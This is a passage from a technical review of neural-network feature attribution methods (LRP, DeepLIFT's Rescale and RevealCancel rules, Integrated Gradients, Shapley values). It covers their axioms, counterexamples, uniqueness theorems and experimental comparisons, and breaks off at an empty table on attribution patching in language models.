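The problem also affected the common choice α = 2 and β = 1, although its matrices contain negative entries. It was weaker on VGG-16 with α = 5 and β = 4, but large values made the maps noisy. The matrix theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation or deconvolutional networks, because their extra ReLU makes the backward pass nonlinear. Their maps failed the tests too.

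The basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation avoids this problem because it equals Gradient × Input in these networks. Integrated Gradients and occlusion avoid it because they don't modify backpropagation. Of the modified rules, only DeepLIFT avoided it. DeepLIFT keeps positive and negative relevance separate, but a negative weight moves relevance from one to the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, DeepLIFT's maps converged too. Treating the two signs separately therefore doesn't cause the problem as long as they can still affect each other.

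A common remedy uses the basic rule in the final dense layers and an αβ-rule in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, this let the final layers make some regions of the map brighter or darker, but not change the details within them. On ResNet-50, it didn't prevent the convergence. Sixt and colleagues suggest that the fault went unnoticed partly because standard test images contain a single object, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object. They think low-level features may be enough for some uses, such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in a brain scan.

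### The backward pass as a game

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) instead interprets the backward pass of the αβ-rules as a game between two players. They start at the output and, at each unit, choose whether to stop or move to one of its inputs. The turn changes when a move follows a negative weight. In a ReLU network, one equilibrium of this game gives a probability for every route back to the input. A pixel's αβ-attribution is exactly the sum of the weighted routes that reach it on one player's turn, minus the sum of those that reach it on the other's. Earlier theory had justified only the rule that ignores negative contributions.

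The paper then repeats the randomization test on the routes instead of the maps. It measures the distance between two sets of route probabilities, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they share no routes. The distance rose sharply as soon as the first layer was random and stayed near its value for a completely random network, even where the maps still looked alike. The paper concludes that adding up the routes into a map removes the dependence on later layers.

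This explains where the information goes, but the paper accepts that the maps still fail the randomization test. On an image transformer, the αβ-rule's map for a fully randomized network still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original map, the highest of any method tested. The change in routes is also unsurprising, because the route probabilities are calculated from the weights that the test randomizes.

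*Playing the Network Backward* also cites a 2023 paper by Binder and colleagues on the shortcomings of such randomization tests. Even if those tests are flawed, Sixt and colleagues' proof and their comparison of two classes on the same network don't rely on them.

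## Which axioms each multiplier satisfies, and whether they should decide

Experiments such as the randomization tests can show that a rule is broken, but they rarely show which of two working rules divides the credit correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of a test that distinguished between faults caused by unnatural test inputs, by the network and by the attribution method. They therefore started from axioms, properties that any attribution method ought to have, and checked which methods had them.

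Eight such properties matter for the choice of multiplier:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the reference differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero attribution.
- Dummy: a feature on which the function doesn't depend gets 0.
- Completeness: the attributions add up to S(x) − S(x₀).
- Linearity: if a network computes aF + bG, its attributions are a times those for F plus b times those for G.
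- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the reference, they get equal attributions.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.
- Continuity: a small enough change in the input changes the attributions only slightly.
- Input-shift invariance: adding a constant to every input, and adjusting the first layer's biases so that the outputs stay the same, leaves the attributions unchanged.

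The table's entries for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are for the case where biases keep their own share of the relevance. The table excludes inputs where a kink makes a derivative undefined.

| Axiom | Derivative at the input | Derivative at the reference | Reference slope (Rescale) | Output-to-input ratio (LRP) | Path average (Integrated Gradients) | Separate multipliers (RevealCancel) |
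|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dummy | Yes | Yes | No | In ReLU networks | Yes | No |
| Completeness | No | No | Yes | Only for the whole output, with biases | Yes | Yes |
| Linearity | Yes | Yes | Yes, for networks run side by side | Yes, for networks run side by side | Yes | Yes, for networks run side by side |
| Symmetry | Yes | Yes | If the wiring is symmetric | In ReLU networks, or if the wiring is symmetric | Yes | If the wiring is symmetric |
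| Implementation invariance | Yes | Yes | No | In ReLU networks | Yes | No |
| Continuity | If f is smooth | Yes | If no unit's reference value is at a kink | If f is smooth and f(0) = 0 | If f is smooth | For a single unit |
| Input-shift invariance | If the reference shifts too | If the reference shifts too | If the reference shifts too | No | If the reference shifts too | If the reference shifts too |

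### Counterexamples behind the table

The derivative at the input and the output-to-input ratio fail sensitivity on the saturating function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), and the derivative at the reference fails it on the thresholded unit ReLU(x − 10). The other three multipliers satisfy sensitivity because they are complete and give nothing to unchanged features, so when only one feature changes, it gets the whole change in output. Both conditions are necessary. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that completeness alone doesn't imply sensitivity, since a method could give the whole change to a feature that stayed the same.

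The continuity row is based mostly on jumps described earlier. These occur in ReLU(x − 10) for the derivative at the input and the output-to-input ratio, in ReLU(x₁ + x₂) for the reference slope, and in max(x₁, x₂) for Integrated Gradients. RevealCancel has no jump at a single unit, but in a deeper network a hidden unit can move from the positive to the negative group as its net change crosses zero, and the shares of its inputs then jump. Lundstrom and colleagues prove a limit on how fast Integrated Gradients attributions can change in smooth networks. If no partial derivative exceeds M in absolute value, the gradient changes at a rate of at most L, and feature i has a range of r, then that feature's attribution changes at most M + rL/2 times as fast as the input.

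Sarpong and Commey published a similar matrix for a longer list of methods, but some of its entries are wrong or missing. It marks Integrated Gradients as continuous without any condition, but max(x₁, x₂) is a counterexample. It leaves the symmetry entry for Gradient × Input blank, although the method satisfies symmetry. If swapping two features never changes the output, their partial derivatives are equal wherever the features have equal values. It also marks DeepLIFT as satisfying dummy and symmetry, which is true only for some ways of writing the network.

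Whether Integrated Gradients passes the input-shift test depends on the reference. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) reports research in which plain gradients passed this test and Integrated Gradients failed it. Take S = 3x at x = 2, where Integrated Gradients with a reference of 0 gives 6. Now add 1 to every input and change the network to compute 3(x − 1), so the same case has x = 3. With the reference still at 0, the attribution becomes 9, but if the reference also moves to 1, it stays at 6. The failure comes from the reference, not the averaging, because 0 means something different after the shift. This is a fair reason to check how the data were scaled before using an all-zero reference. LRP has no reference to move, so it can't be repaired in this way.

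### May the result depend on how the network is written?

Sundararajan and colleagues' main objection to DeepLIFT and LRP is that they break implementation invariance. Their counterexample consists of two networks:

F = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

G = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The inner parts of F and G differ only when x₁ is below 1, where both outputs are 0, so F and G are the same function. The output rises from 0 at the reference (0, 0) to 1 at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1.

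| Method | x₁ and x₂ in F | x₁ and x₂ in G |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| Rescale | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| LRP, bias keeps its share | 3 and −1 | 3 and −1 |
| LRP, inputs receive the bias's share in proportion to their contributions | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| RevealCancel | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |

Under the Rescale rule, the outer ReLU's summed input goes from −1 to 1 in F, so its slope is 1/2. In G, the inner ReLU has already applied the threshold, so the outer ReLU's summed input goes from 0 to 1 and its slope is 1. The attribution of x₂ is twice as large in G as in F because the two networks subtract a constant from x₁ at different points.

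LRP fails in this example only if it redistributes the bias's share to the inputs. If the bias keeps its share, LRP equals Gradient × Input in any ReLU network, so it depends only on the function the network computes. This version fails with other activation functions, even with a single feature. A network can compute tanh(x) with a sigmoid σ, because tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1 for every x. At x = 1, LRP gives x a relevance of 0.76 if the network uses a tanh unit. If it uses the sigmoid, x gets 1.76 and the bias gets −1.

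RevealCancel also passes the example but fails a similar one. The function ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − x₂) stays the same if the network computes ReLU(x₁) as ReLU(2x₁) − ReLU(x₁). But at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the attributions to x₁ and x₂ change from 1 and −1 to 1.2 and −1.2, because the extra terms enlarge both the positive and the negative group.

These failures also cause violations of other axioms. A network that computes F − G always returns 0, so the dummy axiom requires both features to get 0, but the Rescale rule gives them −0.5 and 0.5. More generally, any method that is linear for networks run side by side and breaks implementation invariance must also break the dummy axiom. If F and G are the same function but get different attributions, linearity gives F − G a nonzero attribution. The Rescale rule breaks symmetry for the same reason. If the networks read 3x₁ instead of x₁, then x₁ + x₂ + F −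 G equals x₁ + x₂, which is symmetric, but at (1, 1) the rule gives the features 0.5 and 1.5.

### Where the chain rule fails

Sundararajan and colleagues trace the problem to the chain rule, which they say doesn't hold in general for finite slopes. They write that, for two inputs x₀ and x₁,

(f(x₁) − f(x₀)) / (g(x₁) − g(x₀)) ≠ (f(x₁) − f(x₀)) / (h(x₁) − h(x₀)) · (h(x₁) − h(x₀)) / (g(x₁) − g(x₀))

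This is wrong when f, g and h each return a single number. The change in h cancels on the right, so the two sides are equal whenever the denominators aren't zero. Finite slopes therefore multiply along a chain of one-variable functions, just as derivatives do. In the tanh example, the slope of tanh from x = 0 to x = 1 is 0.76, and the slopes of the sigmoid version multiply to the same value, 2 × 0.19 × 2.

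The conclusion is still right, but a chain alone does not produce the failure. With only one feature, completeness alone determines the attribution, however the network is written. With several features but only one layer of activation functions, the Rescale rule gives the same attributions as Integrated Gradients, which depend only on the function. So the two networks must have at least two features that change, and at least one must have two nonlinear steps in a row. F and G meet both conditions. When a unit has several inputs, the slope depends on how far they move it together, and rewriting an earlier layer changes that distance.

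### Whether this is a defect

The argument for the axiom is that attribution assigns credit for the output to the input features, a task defined without reference to hidden units. Sundararajan and colleagues add that training can produce different weights for the same function, depending on initialization, and that it is undesirable for the explanation to change with them. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) similarly argues that without the axiom, attributions may reflect unimportant details of the network's structure instead of its decisions.

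The reply is that some explanations are meant to describe a network's structure. Someone searching a language model for the components behind a behaviour wants to know what this particular network does, and a different network with the same outputs would have different components. Activation patching depends on the implementation for the same reason, and nobody counts that against it. Sarpong and Commey likewise distinguish what a model computes from which features mattered for a prediction.

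This reply defends methods that score hidden units, but it is a much weaker defense of input attributions. F and G respond identically to every change in x₁ and x₂, and it is hard to name a question about those features whose right answer is −0.5 for one network and −1 for the other. The notion of "the computation" is also a problem. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a theorem that, under mild conditions, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task if any translation between network and algorithm is allowed. Anyone who appeals to the network's real computation therefore needs to limit which translations count. Rewriting ReLU(x₁) as ReLU(2x₁) − ReLU(x₁) hardly seems like a new algorithm, but it changes the attributions under RevealCancel.

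Recent methods still adopt the axiom. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which follows paths determined by causal relations among the features, proves that its method satisfies the axiom when the causal graph and mechanisms stay fixed and only the model varies. The condition is sensible because the axiom compares two networks under one explanation method. The same comparison applies to adaptive paths. The path in Guided Integrated Gradients depends on the gradient, and equivalent networks have the same gradients, so they get the same path. Sarpong and Commey nevertheless mark the method as only conditionally invariant because of this dependence.

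### Must the attributions add up?

The case against completeness starts from joint effects. If S = x₁x₂ and both features go from 0 to 1, neither feature changes S without the other, and no experiment on the network can show that the share of x₁ is a half instead of a third. One can conclude that a sensible method shouldn't satisfy completeness, because the axiom requires dividing the effect even when no correct division exists. The same objection applies to Shapley values and to dividing credit for a joint decision among the people who made it. An experimenter who accepts the objection can report the effect of each change separately, without making the effects add up to the total.

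The usual defence of completeness is that attributions need normalising. Without a fixed scale, a method could double all its attributions, and a single attribution would mean nothing. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) argue in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution a meaning, because an attribution of 3 stands for 3 units of the change in output.

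But completeness is a weak form of normalisation, because it limits the total and not the individual attributions. Attributions of 1,000 and −999 also add up to 1. The scale can also be fixed without completeness, since the effect of removing a feature is already in units of the output, whether or not the effects add up. This defence of completeness is strongest when somebody needs the shares themselves, as with an insurance premium, and weakest in a search for components, where researchers average absolute values over many prompts and lose the total anyway.

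Completeness also holds only relative to a single reference. No set of attributions can add up to S(x) − S(x₀) for every x₀ unless the output is constant. If each layer's reference is its average activation, attributions computed between neighbouring layers may not chain together, because a nonlinear layer's output at the average input usually isn't its average output. DeepLIFT avoids this mismatch by running the whole network on one reference input to get every layer's reference.

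Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity from the usual axioms, dropping completeness and the dummy axiom. They first define attributions for functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside, then extend them to any continuous model by building it from such functions. In their simplest version, a feature's attribution is the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary over their whole range. This is easy to interpret, but for S = x₁, with both features between 0 and 1, x₂ gets 0.5 although it has no effect.

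### What the uniqueness theorems prove

Integrated Gradients owes much of its prestige to claims that it is the only method with the right properties. These claims go back to work in economics by Eric Friedman, who studied in 2004 how to divide the cost of a project among the people whose demands it serves. He proved that a method is complete and linear and satisfies the dummy axiom exactly when it is an average of path methods whose paths take each demand from zero to its final value without ever decreasing it. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the theorem to neural networks.

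Lundstrom and colleagues showed that this step was wrong. In Friedman's setting, more demand never lowers the cost, and nobody gets a negative share. A neural network's output can fall as an input rises, so its attributions must be able to be negative. Allowing negative attributions also allows paths that double back. These satisfy all the stated axioms but can give a feature negative credit even when the output never falls as any feature moves towards its actual value, which an average of paths that never double back can't do. To restore the theorem, they add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative credit in this case. With it, the result also covers ReLU networks, provided that the paths don't run along kinks. They leave open whether the original axioms allow anything besides averages of paths, whether or not those paths double back.

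The class is still large. It includes the straight path, the path that changes one feature at a time in a fixed order, and Shapley values, which average over all such orders. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that among single paths, only the straight one preserves symmetry. This was also wrong, because symmetry only restricts features that have equal values in both the reference and the input. A method could preserve symmetry by taking the straight path when x₁ = x₂ and changing x₁ first otherwise. For S = x₁x₂ and a reference of zero, it would attribute 2 to each feature at (2, 2), but 0 to x₁ and 6 to x₂ at (3, 2).

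Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close the gap with an axiom that changing a feature's units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, shouldn't change its attribution, as long as the input, reference and model are all converted. If every feature differs from its reference value, one can choose units in which each goes from 0 to 1. Because all features then have the same start and end values, symmetry forces the straight path, which stays straight when the units are converted back.

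Hidden layers allow a stronger argument for the straight path, because the same activation vector can be written in many coordinate systems. Suppose a layer goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and describe it by the sum s = x₁ + x₂ and the difference d = x₁ − x₂. Since d is 0 at both ends, it is reasonable to require that it get no credit. For S = x₁² − x₂² = s · d, a path that changes x₁ first gives s a credit of 1 and d a credit of −1, while the straight path keeps d at 0 and gives it no credit. Only the straight path meets this requirement for every function and every choice of coordinates. The requirement also rules out Shapley values, which give d a credit of 1/12 for S = x₁²x₂. It is convincing for the residual stream, where no set of axes is special. It is less convincing for MLP neurons, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons a natural set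 of axes.

Another of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's theorems replaces symmetry with proportionality, which requires that when the output depends only on the sum of the features, each feature gets credit in proportion to its value. They justify this with the example of investors who put money into the same fund, and acknowledge that it is less obviously right for a neural network. The Rescale rule makes the same assumption for a single unit. Anyone who prefers RevealCancel's answer for min(3, 2) has a reason to reject the axiom, and without the axiom the theorem gives no basis for choosing a method.

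Another theorem singles out Integrated Gradients by how it treats powers. For S = x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, with a reference of zero, Integrated Gradients gives x₁ 100/101 of the credit, while Shapley values give each feature half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the Integrated Gradients split more equitable because x₁ enters the product a hundred times. But an equal split is also defensible, since the output is zero if either feature is zero.

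None of these theorems shows that the Rescale rule is worse than Integrated Gradients. They all treat an attribution as a property of the function, so they exclude methods that depend on hidden units from the start. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists, and suggest using the less common axioms to decide where Integrated Gradients is the right choice.

### A gradient plus a remainder

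Taimeskhanov and Garreau use the axioms to argue that complete methods have less freedom than they seem to. Suppose a method is complete and linear and satisfies the dummy axiom. Pick any point p and split a smooth model into its tangent at p and a remainder R. The tangent is a constant plus a sum of functions of one feature each, so the axioms fix its attributions, and linearity gives

attribution of i = Δxᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ(p) + (attribution of i for R)

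When p is at the actual input and the reference is zero, every such method is Gradient × Input plus a correction. Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that these methods may have the same faults as Gradient × Input, such as a tendency to highlight edges in images.

However, p can be any point. If p is the reference, the same method equals the derivative at the reference plus a different correction. The formula therefore shows a close relation to Gradient × Input only if the correction is small. The bound on the correction, described earlier, requires that the attributions change little when the model's output changes little. Integrated Gradients doesn't meet that condition. For example, adding 0.01 · sin(10,000(x₁ − x₂)) to any model changes its output by at most 0.01 at any point. But x₁ equals x₂ everywhere on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the added term's gradient stays at 100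 for x₁ and −100 for x₂, and the attributions change by those amounts. Shapley values with a fixed reference do meet the condition, because they use only the model's outputs.

### What complete attributions can't reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what a user can infer from an attribution about the model's behavior on nearby inputs. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a higher credit score would help, or an auditor whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. The paper proves that for complete and linear methods, including Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, the user can do no better than guess at random without knowing more about the model.

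One feature is enough to see why. Let x go from a reference of 0 to 1.

| Function | Attribution of x | Slope at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 |
| 4x up to x = 0.5, then 3 − 2x | 1 | −2 |
| x + 4 · min(1, 2x) | 5 | 1 |

The first two functions have the same attribution, but raising x further increases one output and lowers the other. The first and third respond identically near x = 1, but their attributions differ by a factor of five. If a model with many features is a sum of functions like these, completeness and linearity fix each feature's attribution regardless of the slope at the input. Any rule for interpreting an attribution of 1 must produce the same answer for the rising and the falling function, so its worst-case probabilities of being right about each add up to at most 1, as they would for a coin toss.

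The gradient distinguishes these functions, but only for small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question before running the model on enough changed inputs to answer it. They cite a study of clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero as evidence that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival, an inference their theorem doesn't allow.

The theorem concerns the worst case and may not apply to networks that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this with experiments on eight tabular and image datasets, where complete methods also failed to identify the model's behaviour. Still, completeness was never meant to identify that behaviour. In the first two rows, x raised the output by 1 from its reference value, and an attribution of 1 correctly describes that change. The theorem concerns what users can infer from attributions, and Integrated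 Gradients satisfies both of the axioms involved, so Sarpong and Commey misdescribe it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable axioms.

The theorem also assumes that the reference lies outside the range of changes the user asks about. It therefore doesn't cover activation patching, which asks what happens when one component is set to its reference value. Completeness doesn't guarantee a correct answer to that question either, as the saturating network with both inputs at 1 shows. Experiments are needed to measure how often complete attributions mispredict such resets in trained networks. Some experiments use Sensitivity-n, a property that extends completeness to smaller groups of features.

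## What experiments on small networks found

Ancona and colleagues introduced Sensitivity-n to compare attribution methods by experiment. A method satisfies it if, for every group G of n features,

Σ attributionᵢ over the features i in G = S(x) − S(x with every feature in G at 0)

Sensitivity-n requires the attributions of any n features to sum to the change in output when those features are set to zero. When n is the total number of features, this is completeness with a reference of zero. When n = 1, each attribution must equal the effect of occluding that feature. In the saturating network with both inputs at 1, the Rescale rule and Integrated Gradients give each input 0.5, which satisfies the condition only for n = 2. Occlusion gives each input 0, which satisfies it only for n = 1.

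Ancona and colleagues state that Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, the basic LRP rule, the Rescale rule and occlusion can't satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n unless the model behaves linearly. In a linear model, zeroing a group of features lowers the output by exactly the sum of their terms aᵢxᵢ. In any other model, they argue, the joint effect of some pair of features differs from the sum of their separate effects, so a method that gives each feature one number must fail Sensitivity-n for n = 1 or n = 2.

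The last step of the proof requires features to interact, and nonlinearity alone is not enough. For S = x₁² + x₂², Integrated Gradients gives x₁² and x₂², which satisfies Sensitivity-n for every n. Gradient × Input gives 2x₁² and 2x₂², which does not. Linear models are therefore the only ones on which all five methods satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n, but some of the methods also satisfy it on nonlinear functions without interactions.

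### The 2017 comparison of activation functions

Since exact agreement is rare, Ancona and colleagues measured how closely the two sides of the equation follow each other. For each input and each n, they:

1. drew 100 random groups of n features;
2. added up the attributions in each group;
3. set the group to 0 and recorded the change in output;
4. computed the correlation between the sums and the changes.

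The experiments varied n from 1 to about 80 per cent of the features and averaged the correlations over about 1,000 inputs per dataset. Correlation ignores scale, so a method whose attributions are all double the correct values scores as well as a correct method.

The networks were small even for 2017, apart from Inception V3, a classifier of photographs. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Ancona and colleagues trained a fully connected and a convolutional network with each of four activation functions: ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and softplus. They also used a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and two networks that classify IMDB film reviews by sentiment. One of these was shallow and fully connected, and the other was an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates.

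| Network | Finding |
|---|---|
| All networks with only ReLU | The LRP ratio f(z)/z gives the same attributions as Gradient × Input |
| MNIST, sigmoid or softplus | The LRP ratio fails and departs from the other methods |
| MNIST, fully connected, tanh | Gradient × Input is closer to occlusion than the other backward methods are |
| Most networks without gates | The Rescale rule follows Integrated Gradients closely |
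| IMDB, LSTM | The Rescale rule departs from Integrated Gradients |
| IMDB, shallow network | All methods agree, with nearly perfect correlations for almost every n |

The shallow IMDB network behaved almost linearly, with each word contributing regardless of its context, so tests on it couldn't distinguish the methods. The LSTM result is evidence against using the ordinary gradient for products, but not against DeepLIFT's 2016 product rule.

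*MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) combines the Rescale rule with that product rule, which it extends to products of three factors. The paper applies the combination to VMamba, a much larger image classifier that multiplies input-dependent quantities at every step of a recurrence. The sum of the attributions matched the change in output with a median relative error of about one part in ten million, so completeness holds for products if they have a suitable rule.

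Occlusion did best on the smallest groups, and its correlation fell steadily as the groups grew. Ancona and colleagues also removed pixels one at a time from the input to an MNIST network with sigmoids, in the order each method ranked them. Occlusion's order changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the order from Integrated Gradients had the larger effect. They suggest that removing any single white pixel from the middle of the image had little effect, while removing several together had a large one. On Inception V3, the gradient-based methods often got the sign of a feature's effect wrong.

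### DeepLIFT on digits and DNA

Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT in 2017 by erasing parts of one digit to turn it into another. For a picture of an 8, they computed each pixel's attribution for the class 8 and subtracted its attribution for a target class, such as 3 or 6. They then erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels (a fifth of the image), and measured how far this shifted the log-odds from the original class to the target, across 1,000 images.

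RevealCancel produced the largest shifts. Replacing it with the Rescale rule in some layers made the results worse. Integrated Gradients, with either 5 or 10 steps, did about as well as Gradient × Input. Shrikumar and colleagues infer that saturation and thresholding are uncommon on MNIST, which makes the dataset poorly suited to showing the benefits of a path average.

The DNA experiment used random sequences of 200 letters with up to three copies of the motifs for two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, inserted at known positions. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither. A network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer learned three tasks, which were to detect GATA1, TAL1 and the presence of both. A good attribution method should credit TAL1 motifs on the TAL1 task, ignore them on the GATA1 task, and give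 them extra credit on the third task when GATA1 is also present.

Gradient × Input had the thresholding problem. Its scores jumped once a motif match reached a certain strength and then hardly distinguished moderate matches from strong ones, so weak chance matches could receive too much credit. On the task that needed both motifs, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and the Rescale rule occasionally gave a strong TAL1 match no positive credit. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this. Using it in the convolutional layers as well added noise, and the Rescale rule worked better there.

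The best rule therefore differed between layers. It also differed between datasets, since RevealCancel was better throughout on MNIST. RevealCancel may have helped in the fully connected layer because the signals from the two motifs are combined there, and detecting both resembles taking a minimum. However, this evidence comes from one small architecture.

The methods can also disagree when motifs are planted in the sequences. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) applies Integrated Gradients, a version of DeepLIFT that averages over references, and direct sequence mutation to one convolutional network for the same pair of proteins. On the five sequences it shows, the methods disagree heavily, sometimes about whether a true motif counts for or against the prediction.

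### A system with known equations

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) used the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that describe a simplified form of convection. The system is chaotic, so in some regions tiny differences in the starting state soon lead to very different outcomes. A ReLU network with three hidden layers learned to predict the three variables a quarter of a time unit ahead, and explained 99.99 per cent of their variance.

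Because the equations are known, Higgs and colleagues could calculate how the true outcome responds to each variable without using the network. They built three answer keys from these true derivatives:

- the derivative itself, to compare with the plain gradient;
- the derivative multiplied by the variable's value, to compare with Gradient × Input and LRP;
- the derivative averaged along a line from the mean state and multiplied by the change in the variable, to compare with Integrated Gradients and Shapley values.

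Apart from the positive-only LRP rule, the methods matched their own answer keys well. The sizes of their attributions correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching key, but only at 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. The signs agreed with the matching key in 90 to 100 per cent of cases and with a mismatched one in 65 to 76 per cent. Higgs and colleagues conclude that the methods measure different things rather than approximating one true explanation.

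Part of this result follows from the experiment's design, because each key applies a method's own formula to the true derivatives. The experiment tests whether the network has learned those derivatives, but it can't show that one formula divides credit better than another. It also left out both of DeepLIFT's rules.

Surprisingly, attributions could differ most from the equations where the network's forecasts were best. Errors grow slowly in these stable regions, so a network can have the wrong derivatives and still predict well. Attributions that accurately describe such a network will then differ from the equations.

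### Other tests with a planted answer

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, generated tables with 20 features, of which only five or six affected the label, and trained a ReLU network on each of three tasks. The numbers below are rank correlations between the attributions and the true contributions, averaged over four runs. DeepExplainer, from the SHAP library, uses DeepLIFT's Rescale multipliers and averages over many references.

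| Task | Gradient × Input | Integrated Gradients | DeepExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.521 | 0.559 | 0.642 |
| Nonlinear, few features | 0.400 | 0.403 | 0.511 |
| Products of features | 0.431 | 0.432 | 0.466 |

Averaging 50 gradients along a path did almost no better than a single gradient on the two nonlinear tasks. DeepExplainer did better, but it used 200 training examples as references while Integrated Gradients used only their mean, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the multiplier. Katakam's own method, which filters the gradient through the directions that matter most across the training set, had the highest rank correlation on all three tasks.

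The answer key is also open to question. For the nonlinear tasks, it is the gradient of the true scoring function times the input, so it favours local attributions. The networks on those tasks fitted their noisy training labels perfectly, which may have required using the irrelevant features. If so, an attribution that correctly credited those features would be scored as wrong. In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, a method that used information about causal relations found the driving genes in simulated data better than Integrated Gradients or DeepSHAP, the method behind DeepExplainer. The same doubt applies there, because a network can predict well from genes that the driving genes merely influence.

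The choice of reference also mattered in image tests. Recent versions of Integrated Gradients follow curved paths taken from generative models. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) replaced these paths with straight lines between the same end points, and the results were as good or better. A method that averages over straight paths from several random-noise references ranked first among 15 methods on seven of nine measures.

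Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three sets of pictures: one with a watermark on 80 per cent of dogs and 20 per cent of cats, one with it on half of each, and one without it. The first network used the watermark, since its score for separating the classes fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer correlated with the class. Yet Integrated Gradients, two LRP rules and two other methods highlighted the watermark in all three networks. Whether the test picture had the watermark explained more than 45 per cent of the variance in the watermark's relative importance, while the training set explained at most 3 per cent.

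This is a serious warning for anyone who uses such maps to find out what a network has learned. But Clark and colleagues took absolute values, so their maps don't show whether the watermark pushed consistently towards "dog", as one would expect in the first network. The network trained without watermarks also did slightly worse on pictures with watermarks, so some of the importance assigned to that region may be accurate.

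### What erasure tests can and can't establish

Most of these comparisons test an attribution by erasing features and measuring how the output changes, so the result depends on what replaces the erased features. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested over 15 methods on one image classifier and found that the ranking changed with the replacement. They prove that this happens even for a linear model. If the test sets features to zero, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion are optimal, but if it adds random noise, the plain gradient is. In the earlier example of two investments, setting an investment to zero removes everything it earned, while adding noise changes the total in proportion to the return per dollar. The replacement therefore determines whether the test addresses the global or the local question, and methods designed for that question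 score better.

Kakati and Puhan's results show the same dependence in practice. When they replaced pixels with the mean colour, their reference-slope method beat Integrated Gradients and an LRP method on two sizes of VMamba. When they used a blurred copy of the image instead, their method no longer consistently beat LRP.

Erasure also produces inputs unlike the training data, so the output may drop because the picture is strange and not because a feature is missing. Picard and colleagues found that the usual replacements for erased pixels either leave information behind or make the picture unnatural. Higgs and colleagues raise a similar problem for weather data, where physical laws tie variables together and changing one alone gives an impossible state. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) points out that tests using random groups of pixels, such as Sensitivity-n, treat pixels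 as independent, although an image's content lies in larger shapes.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed retraining the network after each round of erasure, so that blanked-out features are no longer unfamiliar to it. In a demonstration with 4 informative features out of 16, a ranking that put the useless features first caused no loss of accuracy until 75 per cent of the features were gone, correctly showing that the ranking was bad. But the retrained network may rely on features that the original ignored. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains that the pattern of blanks can also reveal the class. The test may also fail to distinguish between methods. On two real datasets, Katakam's five methods scored about 0.4 and differed by less than 0.01.

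A good score also doesn't guarantee a sensible attribution. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong attribution that outperformed leading methods on existing measures.

An erasure test gives a direct answer when the replacement is the change someone wants to know about. If a lender asks how a score would change with one field blank, running the model that way gives the answer, and an attribution that predicts otherwise is wrong for that purpose. The same attribution may still be right about a different replacement, or about how to divide an effect that several features produce together.

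## Which multiplier best predicts interventions in language models

The results of many erasure tests depend on the choice of replacement value. This choice is easier inside a language model, because activation patching takes the new value from a second prompt. A multiplier's estimate for a component can then be checked against the result of a particular patching experiment.

### Relevance patching and attribution patching

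Rezaei Jafari and colleagues made this comparison on a standard task called indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "Then, Tom and Anna went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", which the model should continue with "Anna". Each prompt is paired with an otherwise identical one in which the two names are swapped. They built 100 such pairs from three templates and used the difference between the two names' logits as the score. In each of eight models, they patched the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs. The table gives the correlation between the measured effects and the estimates from attribution patching (AtP) and relevance patching (RelP).

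| Model | MLP outputs, AtP | MLP outputs, RelP | Residual stream, AtP | Residual stream, RelP | Attention outputs, AtP | Attention outputs, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
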